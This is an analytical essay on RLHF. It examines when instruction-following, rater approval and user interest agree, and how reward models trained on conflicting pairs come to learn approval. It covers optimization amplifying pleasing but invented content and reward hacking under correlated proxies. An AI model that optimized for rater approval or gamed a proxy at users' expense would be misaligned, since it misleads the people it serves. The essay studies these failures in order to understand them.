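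The user also knows what they want and has a fair idea of what "formal" means in their office, so their request describes the need quite well, and following it meets that need.

Because the stakes of ordinary requests are low, a rater's penalty is roughly proportional to the user's loss. A bad edit wastes a minute of the user's time, and a rater marks it down by a point or two. When the stakes are high, the penalty can be too small for the loss. A rater might take off only one point for a wrong number in an otherwise excellent answer about medication, even though the error could seriously harm the user.

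Finally, nobody else is affected, at least not yet. If the user had asked for a cruel message to a colleague, a rater following OpenAI's rules against harm should prefer a milder draft. Approval would then differ from the instruction because of the colleague, who is part of neither the instruction target nor the interest target.

The usage studies don't measure how many requests have all four traits, and plenty lack at least one. Over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, according to OpenAI figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, and seven in ten of the health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, when it is harder to check an answer with a doctor. About 10% of messages are requests for tutoring or teaching, where the student sees the solution immediately but may not find out until the exam whether they learned anything. Requests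 for help with emails involve a recipient as well as the user. Everyday use is probably mostly low stakes, but that is a judgment based on topic labels, which don't record what depended on the answer.

InstructGPT's evaluations give some indirect evidence that, on ordinary customer requests, raters would seldom have to choose between pleasing the user and protecting someone else. Labelers so rarely flagged answers to these requests for harmful advice or for violent, sexual or denigrating content that OpenAI couldn't find statistically significant differences between models.

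These traits don't necessarily predict satisfied users. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to detect signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, where there was one. By July 2025, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. But the ratio was only 1.7 for images and other media and 2.7 for technical help, compared with more than 7 for self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and games. Users can immediately see that a picture has the wrong number of chairs or that a program crashes, but they have little to check in a chat about their day. Visible results may therefore lower the average rating while making each rating a better guide to whether the answer worked.

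### What a request reveals about the user's interest

A user's instructions are likely to match their interests because the user knows their own situation far better than a rater or a model does. If they took the trouble to ask for three sentences, they probably have a reason that doesn't appear in the conversation, such as a manager who reads only short messages. The request is therefore often the best available evidence of what would help. An assistant that ignored the limit because it judged eleven sentences more informative would usually be wrong.

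A request is strong evidence about matters the user already understands, such as the format they need, the audience and the purpose, but weaker evidence about matters they are asking about because they don't understand them. Chatterji and colleagues classified 49% of messages as "asking", which means seeking information or advice, and 40% as "doing", which means having ChatGPT produce something. One of their examples of asking is a user who wants to know what to look for when choosing a health plan. That request is excellent evidence that the user needs help choosing, but it doesn't show which plan features matter to them, because they don't know that yet.

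A request is also evidence only of what the person wants now. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them, and this applies equally to what they request. But when someone asks for a more formal paragraph, what they want now usually differs too little from their longer-term interest to matter.

### Why the better answer wins on every target

Whether the targets coincide depends on which answers are available, and so on where the developer got them.

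*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows how much two models' answers to the same request could differ in 2022. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts, none of which mentioned a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list. These answers are easy to rank without a theory of user interest, because GPT-3 didn't do either task and so did badly on instruction, approval and interest alike.

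A conflict pair requires a more specific kind of fault, such as the invented budget decision in Answer C, which a hurried reader would welcome. A weak model is more likely to ramble or miss the point, as in Answer D, which ranks last under every target.

Two summaries of the meeting might both be fluent and accurate, but one mentions the supplier before the delay and the other ends with a polite offer to expand. The rater might like the offer, while the user has to delete it before sending the summary. Or the rater might prefer one order of events and the manager another. When the summaries are about equally competent, small matters of taste and circumstance decide the ranking, and there is no particular reason for these to favor the same answer on every target.

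### A model of shared competence

A simple statistical model makes this argument more precise. Let C be the competence of an answer, meaning how well it understands the task, gets the facts right and expresses them. Suppose each target scores the answer by adding something of its own:

instruction score = C + u₁

approval score = C + u₂

interest score = C + u₃

The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent of C and of one another, and have the same variance. Statisticians call this a common-factor model, because one hidden factor links several measurements. The correlation between any two targets is then

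r = variance of C / (variance of C + variance of u)

If competence has a variance of 4 and each independent part has a variance of 1, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the variance of competence falls to 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. These numbers are made up for illustration.

The correlation r also determines how often conflict pairs arise. If all the quantities follow a normal distribution, the three targets rank a random pair of answers the same way with probability 1/4 + 3 arcsin(r)/(2π).

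| Variance of competence | Variance of each independent part | Correlation between targets | Pairs ranked the same way by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

The last row shows agreement by chance alone, since three coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.8, nearly a third of pairs are conflict pairs, mostly ones where the two answers are about equally competent. All three targets prefer the more competent answer about 99% of the time when it leads by 4 points of competence, but only about 26% of the time when it leads by half a point.

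The model predicts that agreement weakens when the candidates vary less in competence. A high average reduces that variation only when the task limits how good an answer can be. A three-sentence summary of a short meeting can only get so good, so strong language models' answers will cluster near the top. On a hard research problem, the same models' answers may vary in competence as much as ever.

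In this model, the independent parts don't get bigger. The rater likes polite offers as much as before, but there is less difference in competence to outweigh that preference. Two competent answers are also both useful, so a conflict over which is better may do the user little harm.

The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats every pair of targets alike, but a rater sees the instruction and not the user's life, so approval probably tracks instruction more closely than interest. It also assumes that the independent parts stay the same size as language models improve. A more capable language model might be better at writing answers that please without helping, in which case agreement would fall faster than predicted.

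### InstructGPT's gains, attribute by attribute

If competence links the targets, a model that becomes much more competent should improve on all of them together, as InstructGPT did. Labelers preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. It also attempted the right task more often, followed constraints more often, made up information about half as often, and gave answers more suitable for a customer assistant. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

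The comparison is a limited test of the model. GPT-3 had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training, so the gains come from both stages together. The gains are also averages over many answers. If a language model followed constraints better on some requests and was more accurate on others, both averages would rise even if no single answer had both qualities.

GPT-3 was also a weak baseline for following instructions. When OpenAI put carefully chosen examples before each request to make GPT-3 behave more like an assistant, labelers' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. This drop is consistent with a smaller gap in competence, though the percentages measure only labelers' approval.

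Toxic language was a partial exception to the joint gains. OpenAI tested for it with a public collection of text openings, many chosen because they invite offensive continuations. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. It did no better than GPT-3 without that instruction, and much worse when told to be toxic. Better instruction-following therefore helps other people only when the instructions themselves do. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic, but labelers liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or degenerate.

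### Correlations between rated attributes

A closer test uses separate scores for the same answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, published about 37,000 answers with ratings from 0 to 4 on the five attributes that HelpSteer2 reused in 2024. Here are each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Spread, HelpSteer | Spread, HelpSteer2 |
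|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Coherence behaves as the model predicts. Its average score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, its spread shrank, and its correlation with helpfulness fell. When nearly every answer is coherent, coherence can't do much to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for the weaker correlation.

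Correctness seems to follow the opposite pattern. NVIDIA used stronger models for HelpSteer2 than for HelpSteer, yet correctness and helpfulness became more closely linked. This would refute the claim that better models always mean weaker agreement, but not the common-factor model, because the spread of both scores increased. All of HelpSteer's answers came from a single model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2's came from three generations of NVIDIA models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, from another company's model, and in 5.9% of cases from people. The two answers to each request always came from different sources. Average helpfulness rose only from 2.79 to 2.87, so HelpSteer2's answers weren't uniformly excellent.

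The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in correlation the wider spread explains. In the common-factor model, the covariance of two scores equals the variance of the part they share, and this covariance rose from 0.83 to 1.52. If the independent parts had varied as much as they did in HelpSteer, the correlation would have risen from 0.85 to about 0.91. It actually rose to 0.94, so the wider spread explains only part of the increase.

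The difference in correlation may come from the number of raters. HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, while HelpSteer2 kept three and discarded answers on which they strongly disagreed. Combining ratings removes some random error, which alone can raise a correlation. The requests also changed, from long business tasks to short conversational messages. Because the two datasets differ in so many ways, they are compatible with the prediction but are a poor test of it. A better test would keep the requests, raters and guidelines the same and change only how much the answers differ in competence.

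Here too, NVIDIA counted doing what the instruction asks as part of correctness. One of HelpSteer's examples for annotators asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light. The first sample response just copies the passage's opening sentence. Nothing in it is false, but the guidelines give it 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it doesn't do the task. The 0.94 correlation between the two scores is therefore partly a result of their overlapping definitions.

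In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored instruction-following and truthfulness separately, which is closer to the distinction needed here. But Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust the scores because nobody had checked them against human judgments. If an answer gets high marks for both, it may deserve them, or the marks may only reflect GPT-4's overall preference for the answer.

### Real agreement or a general impression?

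People have the same tendency. A rater who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, including qualities they haven't examined. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920.

The halo effect is a problem for the common-factor model because it can produce the same correlations between scores. Suppose correctness and helpfulness were unrelated in a set of answers, each with a variance of 1, and a rater added the same general impression, also with a variance of 1, to both scores. The scores would have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst with only the scores couldn't tell whether this correlation came from the competence of the answers or the rater's general impression.

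Some patterns in the HelpSteer data are evidence against a halo effect that covers every attribute. Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, and humor was slightly negatively correlated with overall quality (−0.10) in Open Assistant, an earlier volunteer dataset. This evidence is limited because verbosity and humor are more descriptions than compliments, and a rater who loves an answer has no reason to call it wordy. Coherence is a compliment, but the guidelines discourage raters from letting helpfulness determine its score. Under them, the copied sentence about blue light gets full marks for coherence despite scoring 0 for helpfulness.

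In a regression on HelpSteer, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness. Coherence therefore explains almost nothing more once correctness is known, even though its own correlation with helpfulness is 0.63. Perhaps models that understand a task tend to write about it both correctly and clearly. Raters who scored every attribute from a general impression of the response would produce much the same pattern.

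Essay scoring offers a more direct measurement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve AI judges score essays on several traits. The raw correlations between trait scores were high (0.48 to 0.79), but the paper attributes most of this to real ability, since good writers tend to be good at several things. On a residual measure intended to isolate the rater's contribution, the AI judges' median was 0.19 for one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. For another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

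Real co-movement and halo were both present, and the people generally showed more halo than the AI judges. The judges had shown more halo when the audit compared them with human scores from a different collection of essays, so a difference between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 shouldn't be given much weight either. Essays also differ from chat answers, and subtracting the residual figures from the raw ones doesn't show how much agreement is real.

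A common remedy is to have a judge score one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. This should help, but a judge can form a general impression of an answer without seeing the other criteria. Using different raters for different attributes is safer. If one person's correctness scores still predict another's helpfulness scores, one rater's private impression can't be the reason, though the same confident tone might have influenced both raters.

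Measurements that don't depend on a rater avoid the problem. A program scored the toxicity of InstructGPT's answers, although OpenAI also collected human ratings. The program didn't assess helpfulness, yet it measured less toxicity when the request called for respect and more when the request called for toxicity. At least some of InstructGPT's improvement in following instructions was therefore real.

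No comparable measurement exists for the interest target, but *PersonaFeedback* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring it than HelpSteer does. In this benchmark, people chose the answer better suited to a particular user. A reward model then scored the answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes, and none of them correlated much with the people's choices, which means general quality was a poor guide to which answer fitted the user. The benchmark is designed to test personalization, so its pairs probably differ in fit more than ordinary samples do, and the attribute scores are a model's estimates. Even so, this pattern is expected when both answers are competent and the remaining difference depends on who is asking.

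## What reward models and optimization do when the targets agree

When one answer follows the instruction better, earns more approval and serves the user's interests better than another, the preference label doesn't show which of these the rater based the choice on. Training on such labels still usually works on ordinary requests. The mathematics of reward models and RLHF explains why, and also why a small share of pairs in which these targets conflict can determine what the model learns.

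### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and s(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to answer y. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the gap s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) into the probability that a rater prefers y₁. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If a share p of raters prefer y₁, the matching gap is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

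For each label, training tries to lower this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model currently scores Answer A, the accurate meeting summary, one point above Answer C, the one with the invented decision. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose C. A label pushes the two scores apart with strength 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the score of the winning answer, y_w, minus the score of the losing answer, y_l. That strength is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose C, so labels that contradict the current scores change the model more.

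OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, averaging it over all the pairs in a labeler's ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset, so OpenAI kept the pairs from each ranking together.

The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same request. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the loss, so OpenAI had to set the zero point separately, by making the labelers' demonstrations average 0. The loss also doesn't depend on why a labeler preferred an answer.

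### What agreeing pairs leave open

Suppose the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of how well an answer does on each target:

s = a × instruction + b × approval + c × interest

Suppose also that on every labeled pair, the better answer leads by the same amount d on all three. The gap in score is then

a·d + b·d + c·d = (a + b + c)·d

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A reward model that rewards only following the instruction (1, 0, 0) therefore fits the labels exactly as well as one that rewards only serving the user's interest (0, 0, 1). So does a model with weights (3, −1, −1), which would penalize an answer for helping the user when that conflicted with the instruction. Adding a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't rule out any of these models.

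Something other than the labels must then determine the weights. In this toy model, if all three weights start at zero, they receive the same update at every step and end up equal. A real reward model has no ready-made feature for user interest. I expect it to rely on whatever is easiest to compute from the text, and it is easier to compute whether an answer has three sentences than whether it will help the user.

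Experiments with repeated training show that preference labels leave much of a reward model's behavior undetermined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. They diverged more when they came from separate pretraining runs, which didn't involve the preference labels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten on the same preference dataset and found substantial differences in the score gap between preferred and rejected answers, which different zero points alone could not produce. Neither experiment shows which target any of these models had learned.

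The three targets coincide as long as they rank responses in the same order. It is a stronger assumption that the gaps between responses are also the same size on each target. If the gaps differ, a developer with enough labels could in principle tell the targets apart. Suppose response A leads response B by one point on both approval and interest, but leads response C by two points on approval and four on interest. Raters who follow approval will choose A over C 88% of the time, while a reward model of interest would predict 98%.

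Unfortunately, there is another explanation for the 88%. Perhaps the raters do care about interest, but paid only half as much attention to this pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice this way:

log-odds of choosing y₁ = default + attention × (value of y₁ − value of y₂)

Value means what the rater would conclude after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much the difference in value between two responses affects the rater's choice, and the default covers leanings unrelated to value, such as a liking for familiar formats. An interest gap of four with an attention of 0.5 gives log-odds of 2, the same as an approval gap of two with full attention. Xing proves that labels alone can't separate value, attention and defaults, whatever the size of the reward model or the dataset. With suitable defaults, any set of values fits any set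 of choice probabilities.

### Why conflict pairs teach approval

On a conflict pair that sets approval against the user's interest, the approved answer is by definition the one the rater tends to choose, and the label records that choice. The reward model therefore gets a lower average loss by scoring the approved answer above the beneficial one. The data can't correct this because it doesn't include the user's later judgment. Labels can also favor approval over instruction. If raters tend to overlook a broken length limit when the answer is charming, their labels will favor charming answers that break the limit over plainer ones that keep to it.

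When instruction, approval and user interest all favor the same response in a comparison pair, that pair doesn't help the reward model distinguish between them. Which target it learns therefore depends on the pairs where they conflict, even when those pairs are rare. With enough of them, the reward model learns approval.

The number of conflict pairs a reward model needs to learn from them depends on whether the pairs have something in common. If raters keep choosing firm conclusions over accurate ones, the model can learn to score firm conclusions higher. But fifty unrelated conflict pairs give it little to generalize from, and it may treat them as noise.

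Good instructions to raters make pairs where the targets conflict rarer, but they don't change this asymmetry. OpenAI acknowledged that its procedure aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

Approval also depends on what raters fail to notice. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Summaries A and C are far apart in value, but the rater may never find the passage in a sixty-page transcript that shows it. If raters have no other leaning, they will split about evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model will score the two summaries as nearly equal. If they like firm conclusions, it will score C higher. More labels help slowly at best, because the information each label gives about the real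 difference is proportional to the square of the rater's attention. At a tenth of the attention, it takes roughly a hundred times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

Uneven attention can produce a ranking that contradicts the raters' choices. Suppose three answers would be worth 2, 1 and 0 if judged carefully. Raters barely notice that the best answer is better than the middle one (log-odds of 0.1) or the worst one (also 0.1), but they more readily notice that the middle answer is better than the worst (0.5). A majority picks the more valuable answer in every comparison. Yet the scores that best fit these choices are about 0.27 for the best answer and 0.33 for the middle one, because the middle answer's wide margin over the worst outweighs its narrow loss to the best.

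Xing tested whether a single score for each model could explain 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. If it could, the log-odds of each model beating the next would sum to zero around any cycle of models, apart from chance. About 4.2% of the squared log-odds was inconsistent with this, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score did explain the votes. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it may come from pooling different requests and voters. A single score therefore summarizes what voters approve of fairly well, at least when whole models are being compared.

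### A thousand pairs

Suppose a developer tests two reward models, one of approval and one of user interest, on 1,000 labeled pairs of answers. In 950 pairs, approval and interest favor the same answer, so the two models make the same predictions, and raters choose the predicted answer in 684 (72%). In the other 50, approval and interest favor different answers, and raters choose the approved one in 35. Overall, the approval model matches the raters on 719 pairs and the interest model on 699, so their accuracy differs by only two percentage points.

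| Pairs | Number | Approval model correct | Interest model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets agree | 950 | 684 | 684 |
| Approval against interest | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 719 (71.9%) | 699 (69.9%) |

Overall accuracy differs by 2 percentage points, whatever the raters do on the 950 agreeing pairs.

For comparison, OpenAI split its InstructGPT labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers from the training groups and 69.6% on unseen labelers. OpenAI reasonably treated this as a small decrease and a sign that the reward models generalized. But this 2.8-point drop, caused only by a change of raters, is larger than the difference between targeting approval and targeting user interest in the example. A developer who saw a reward model lose 2 points of accuracy would have no particular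 reason to suspect the wrong target.

Chance could also hide the difference. If the developer tested the two reward models on separate samples of 1,000 pairs, sampling error would typically shift the measured difference by about 2 points.

The 50 pairs do separate the models when examined alone. The approval model gets 70% right and the interest model 30%. With 50 coin flips, a split of 35 to 15 or wider would occur less than 1% of the time.

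Conflict pairs would also separate the models during training. Suppose the score is b × approval + c × interest, and the two responses in every pair differ by one point on each target, in the same direction on agreeing pairs and in opposite directions on conflict pairs. The score gap that fits the agreeing pairs is b + c = ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94, and the gap that fits the conflict pairs is b − c = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. So b = 0.90 and c = 0.05, each with a standard error of about 0.16. Any b and c that add up to 0.94 would fit the 950 agreeing pairs equally well, but adding the 50 conflict pairs gives approval nearly all the weight.

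The 50 pairs are hard to find because the labels don't show which answer would have served the user better.

### What optimization does to a trait

For each request, RLHF tries to maximize

average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually the SFT model, and π is the new one, each treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of optimization. (OpenAI's paper uses β for the size of the penalty, which is the reverse.)

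This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β·s(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β·s) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution, π\*, is the maximum because the quantity to maximize equals (ln Z)/β − KL(π ‖ π\*)/β. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at 0, when π equals π\*.

RLHF keeps the starting model's answers and reweights them by score. This can turn a moderate preference among raters into a stronger one in the model. In the conflict pairs above, the approved answer scores 0.85 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, then at β = 1 the new model gives the approved answer rather than the other 70% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. At β = 2 the rate rises to 84%, and at β = 3 to 93%.

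Shapira and colleagues use the reweighting formula to work out how RLHF changes any trait of the answers. Let g(y) measure the trait. It could be 1 if the summary reports an invented decision and 0 otherwise, or it could be a score for how much the answer helps. Write E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers. After RLHF, the average of g is

E₀[g·e^(β·s)] / Z

Subtract the original average, E₀[g], and remember that Z = E₀[e^(β·s)]:

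change in g = (E₀[g·e^(β·s)] − E₀[g]·E₀[e^(β·s)]) / Z

The expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Therefore

change in g = Cov₀(g, e^(β·s)) / Z

A trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated score under the starting model. Nobody has to reward the trait deliberately.

When β is small, e^(β·s) is close to 1 + β·s and Z is close to 1, which gives the first-order form:

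change in g ≈ β × Cov₀(g, s)

The meeting summaries illustrate both formulas. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model writes A, B, C and D in the shares below. One reward model is trained on the preferences of raters who read the whole transcript, and the other on the preferences of raters who skimmed it.

| Answer | Starting share | Score, careful raters | Share after RLHF | Score, skimming raters | Share after RLHF |
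|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, three sentences | 40% | 2 | 60% | 1 | 43% |
| B: accurate, eleven sentences | 30% | 1 | 27% | 0 | 19% |
| C: invented decision | 20% | 0 | 11% | 2 | 35% |
| D: off topic | 10% | −2 | 2% | −2 | 2% |

With careful raters, the invented decision becomes 9 percentage points less common, as the first-order formula predicts. With raters who skim, it becomes 15 points more common, while the formula predicts 14. The approximation is poor for D when raters skim, because it predicts a fall of 13 points from a starting share of 10%, which is impossible.

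If the careful raters' scores measure the user's interest, RLHF with careful raters raises the average interest score from 0.90 to 1.43. With skimming raters, the score still rises to 1.00, because getting rid of D more than makes up for the invented decision becoming nearly twice as common.

If the starting model shows a yes-or-no trait with probability p, the trait's covariance with the score is p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between answers with and without it. When p is 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When p is 1%, it is about 0.01, so weak optimization has about one twenty-fifth of the effect for the same score difference. Demonstrations therefore still matter after preference training begins, because RLHF has little to amplify when the SFT model almost never commits a fault.

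Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in average score between answers with and without the trait equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait, taken over pairs in which only one answer has it. Comparing two summaries that both invent a decision therefore can't affect the difference. The average win rate isn't a safe guide to it either, because log-odds weight lopsided results heavily. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer with the trait in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth. Answers with the trait win 54% of the time on average, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimization makes the trait rarer.

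Strong optimization can reverse the effect that moderate optimization has on how common a trait is. For example, if nine out of ten answers with some trait score one point below the other answers and the tenth scores four points above them, answers with the trait score half a point lower on average. At β = 0.1, RLHF makes the trait less common. At β = 1, the exponential weighting favors the rare high-scoring answers so heavily that the trait becomes more common. This is one reason results for moderate optimization don't carry over to more aggressive training.

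These formulas describe perfect optimization of a fixed reward model, which real training algorithms only approximate. Shapira and colleagues also analyze a simpler method, best-of-N, which draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A similar covariance formula holds exactly for best-of-N. In their experiments with users' mistaken beliefs, the sign of the average score difference predicted whether agreement rose or fell.

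### Applying the formula to the three targets

For approval as the reward model measures it, g is the score itself. A score that varies covaries positively with any increasing function of itself, so measured approval rises whenever the starting model's answers differ in score.

Instruction and interest rise only if they go along with the score. To a first approximation, the change in interest is

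β × correlation × (spread of interest) × (spread of score)

where the spreads are standard deviations across the starting model's answers to one request. The common-factor model, in which shared competence links the targets, gives some idea of the size. With a competence variance of 4 and an independent variance of 1, the covariance between approval and interest is 4, while the variance of approval is 5. Interest then rises by four-fifths as much as approval. If the variance of competence is only 0.25, interest rises by one-fifth as much. It still rises, since there is nothing in that model to make it fall.

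When the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the first-order formula is exact at any optimization strength, so user interest would keep rising with further optimization. If strong optimization hurts users, the relationship between approval and user interest must change among the unusual, very high-scoring answers.

Researchers have sometimes assumed the positive covariance without measuring it. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in part of its theory that better answers tend to be more helpful, correct and coherent together, so that the covariances of these qualities with overall preference have a positive sum. This is plausible for ordinary requests, and the high correlations in NVIDIA's HelpSteer data support it, but those correlations pool many requests and several models. The formula uses the covariance across one starting model's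 answers to a single request, which could be much weaker.

### How an average hides a minority

A developer trains on many kinds of request at once, and Shapira and colleagues show that for weak optimization the covariances simply average. Suppose the covariance between interest and score is +0.10 on 95% of requests and −0.10 on the remaining 5%:

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × (−0.10) = 0.095 − 0.005 = +0.09

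The average benefit to users rises by about 0.09β, but it falls by about 0.10β on the 5% of requests where the targets disagree. An evaluation that reports only the average will show a real improvement, nine-tenths of what perfect agreement would have produced, but not the loss on that 5%.

The average would stop rising only if the covariance on the minority of requests reached −1.9, nineteen times the size of the ordinary one. That could happen, because covariance grows with the stakes, which are far higher for medication than for editing. But if the requests are of similar importance, a developer could optimize for a long time without seeing any sign of the problem in the average.

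The distribution of the 5% of requests where the targets conflict also matters. If they make up one in twenty of each user's requests, each user probably comes out ahead. If they are concentrated in particular subjects, someone who mostly asks about those subjects could be worse off with nearly every answer.

A developer could find the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of request. But the developer would need to know roughly where the conflicts are and have a measure of user interest that doesn't come from the same raters. If the developer uses approval to evaluate the 5%, the model will appear to have improved there too.

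### When ambiguity does no harm

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general account of what data can reveal about a reward function. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would produce the same data, even if the data were unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the developer's intended use.

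By this standard, the ambiguity among the three targets is harmless for the short meeting transcript, but not when the developer uses the same reward model on a request where the best answer depends on the target.

One of their theorems, which might seem to contradict this, shows that under their assumptions comparisons can determine the reward function almost completely, except for its values for events that can't happen. This requires raters who make mistakes, because a rater who never errs reveals only the order of the answers. If raters err more often on close pairs, their choices also show how far apart the answers are, as the 73% and 88% did earlier.

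But the theorem assumes that the labels come from the reward function the developer wants to recover, that labeling errors follow a particular pattern, and that every possible comparison appears an unlimited number of times. If the labels come from approval, a perfect dataset identifies approval perfectly, and so resolves the ambiguity among the targets in favor of approval.

A developer needs a different kind of evidence to learn about user interest. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each can distinguish reward functions that the other can't. For example, a sentence counter adds information about instruction-following, and a user's report a month later would add information about interest. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a related case, where each answer's reward has an average and a spread that pairwise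 labels can't separately identify. Adding two labels that compare an answer with fixed thresholds makes both identifiable.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take, which could help distinguish close pairs from pairs whose differences are hidden. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, response times gave a little information about the size of the difference, while choices gave almost none. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging advice is very different from judging bars, and a rater who skims sixty pages may decide quickly because the difference is hidden. I don't expect response times to be a good measure of user interest, though they might help identify labels that deserve a second look.

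### Approval as a correlated proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies what happens when a developer optimizes an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the behavior of a starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimized for such a proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting model did.

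Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. Among human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible proxy for journey time. When they optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation seen in their driving didn't cover this behavior.

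If we treat approval as the proxy and interest as the true reward, ordinary requests supply the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it then gives some protection:

gain in interest ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting model, and r is the correlation between score and interest. Like KL, the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, but it more heavily penalizes answers that the starting model would rarely give. The guarantee is strongest when r is high and the new model stays close to the starting model.

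For example, suppose that scores are normally distributed, the correlation is 0.8, and RLHF reweights answers as described above. The last column also assumes that score and interest are jointly normal.

| Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in interest | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | None | 1.2 |

Moderate optimization guarantees some benefit even in the worst case. At 1.5 standard deviations, user interest may still rise, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. If the correlation is only 0.2, there is no guarantee even at 0.5 standard deviations.

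Laidlaw and colleagues also ran RLHF on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training with the usual KL penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, while training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. A χ² penalty did slightly better than KL, at 16.94, but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The results support the idea that moderate optimization of a correlated proxy helps and unlimited optimization hurts. The experiment doesn't measure users' interests, because the "true" reward was another model of approval.

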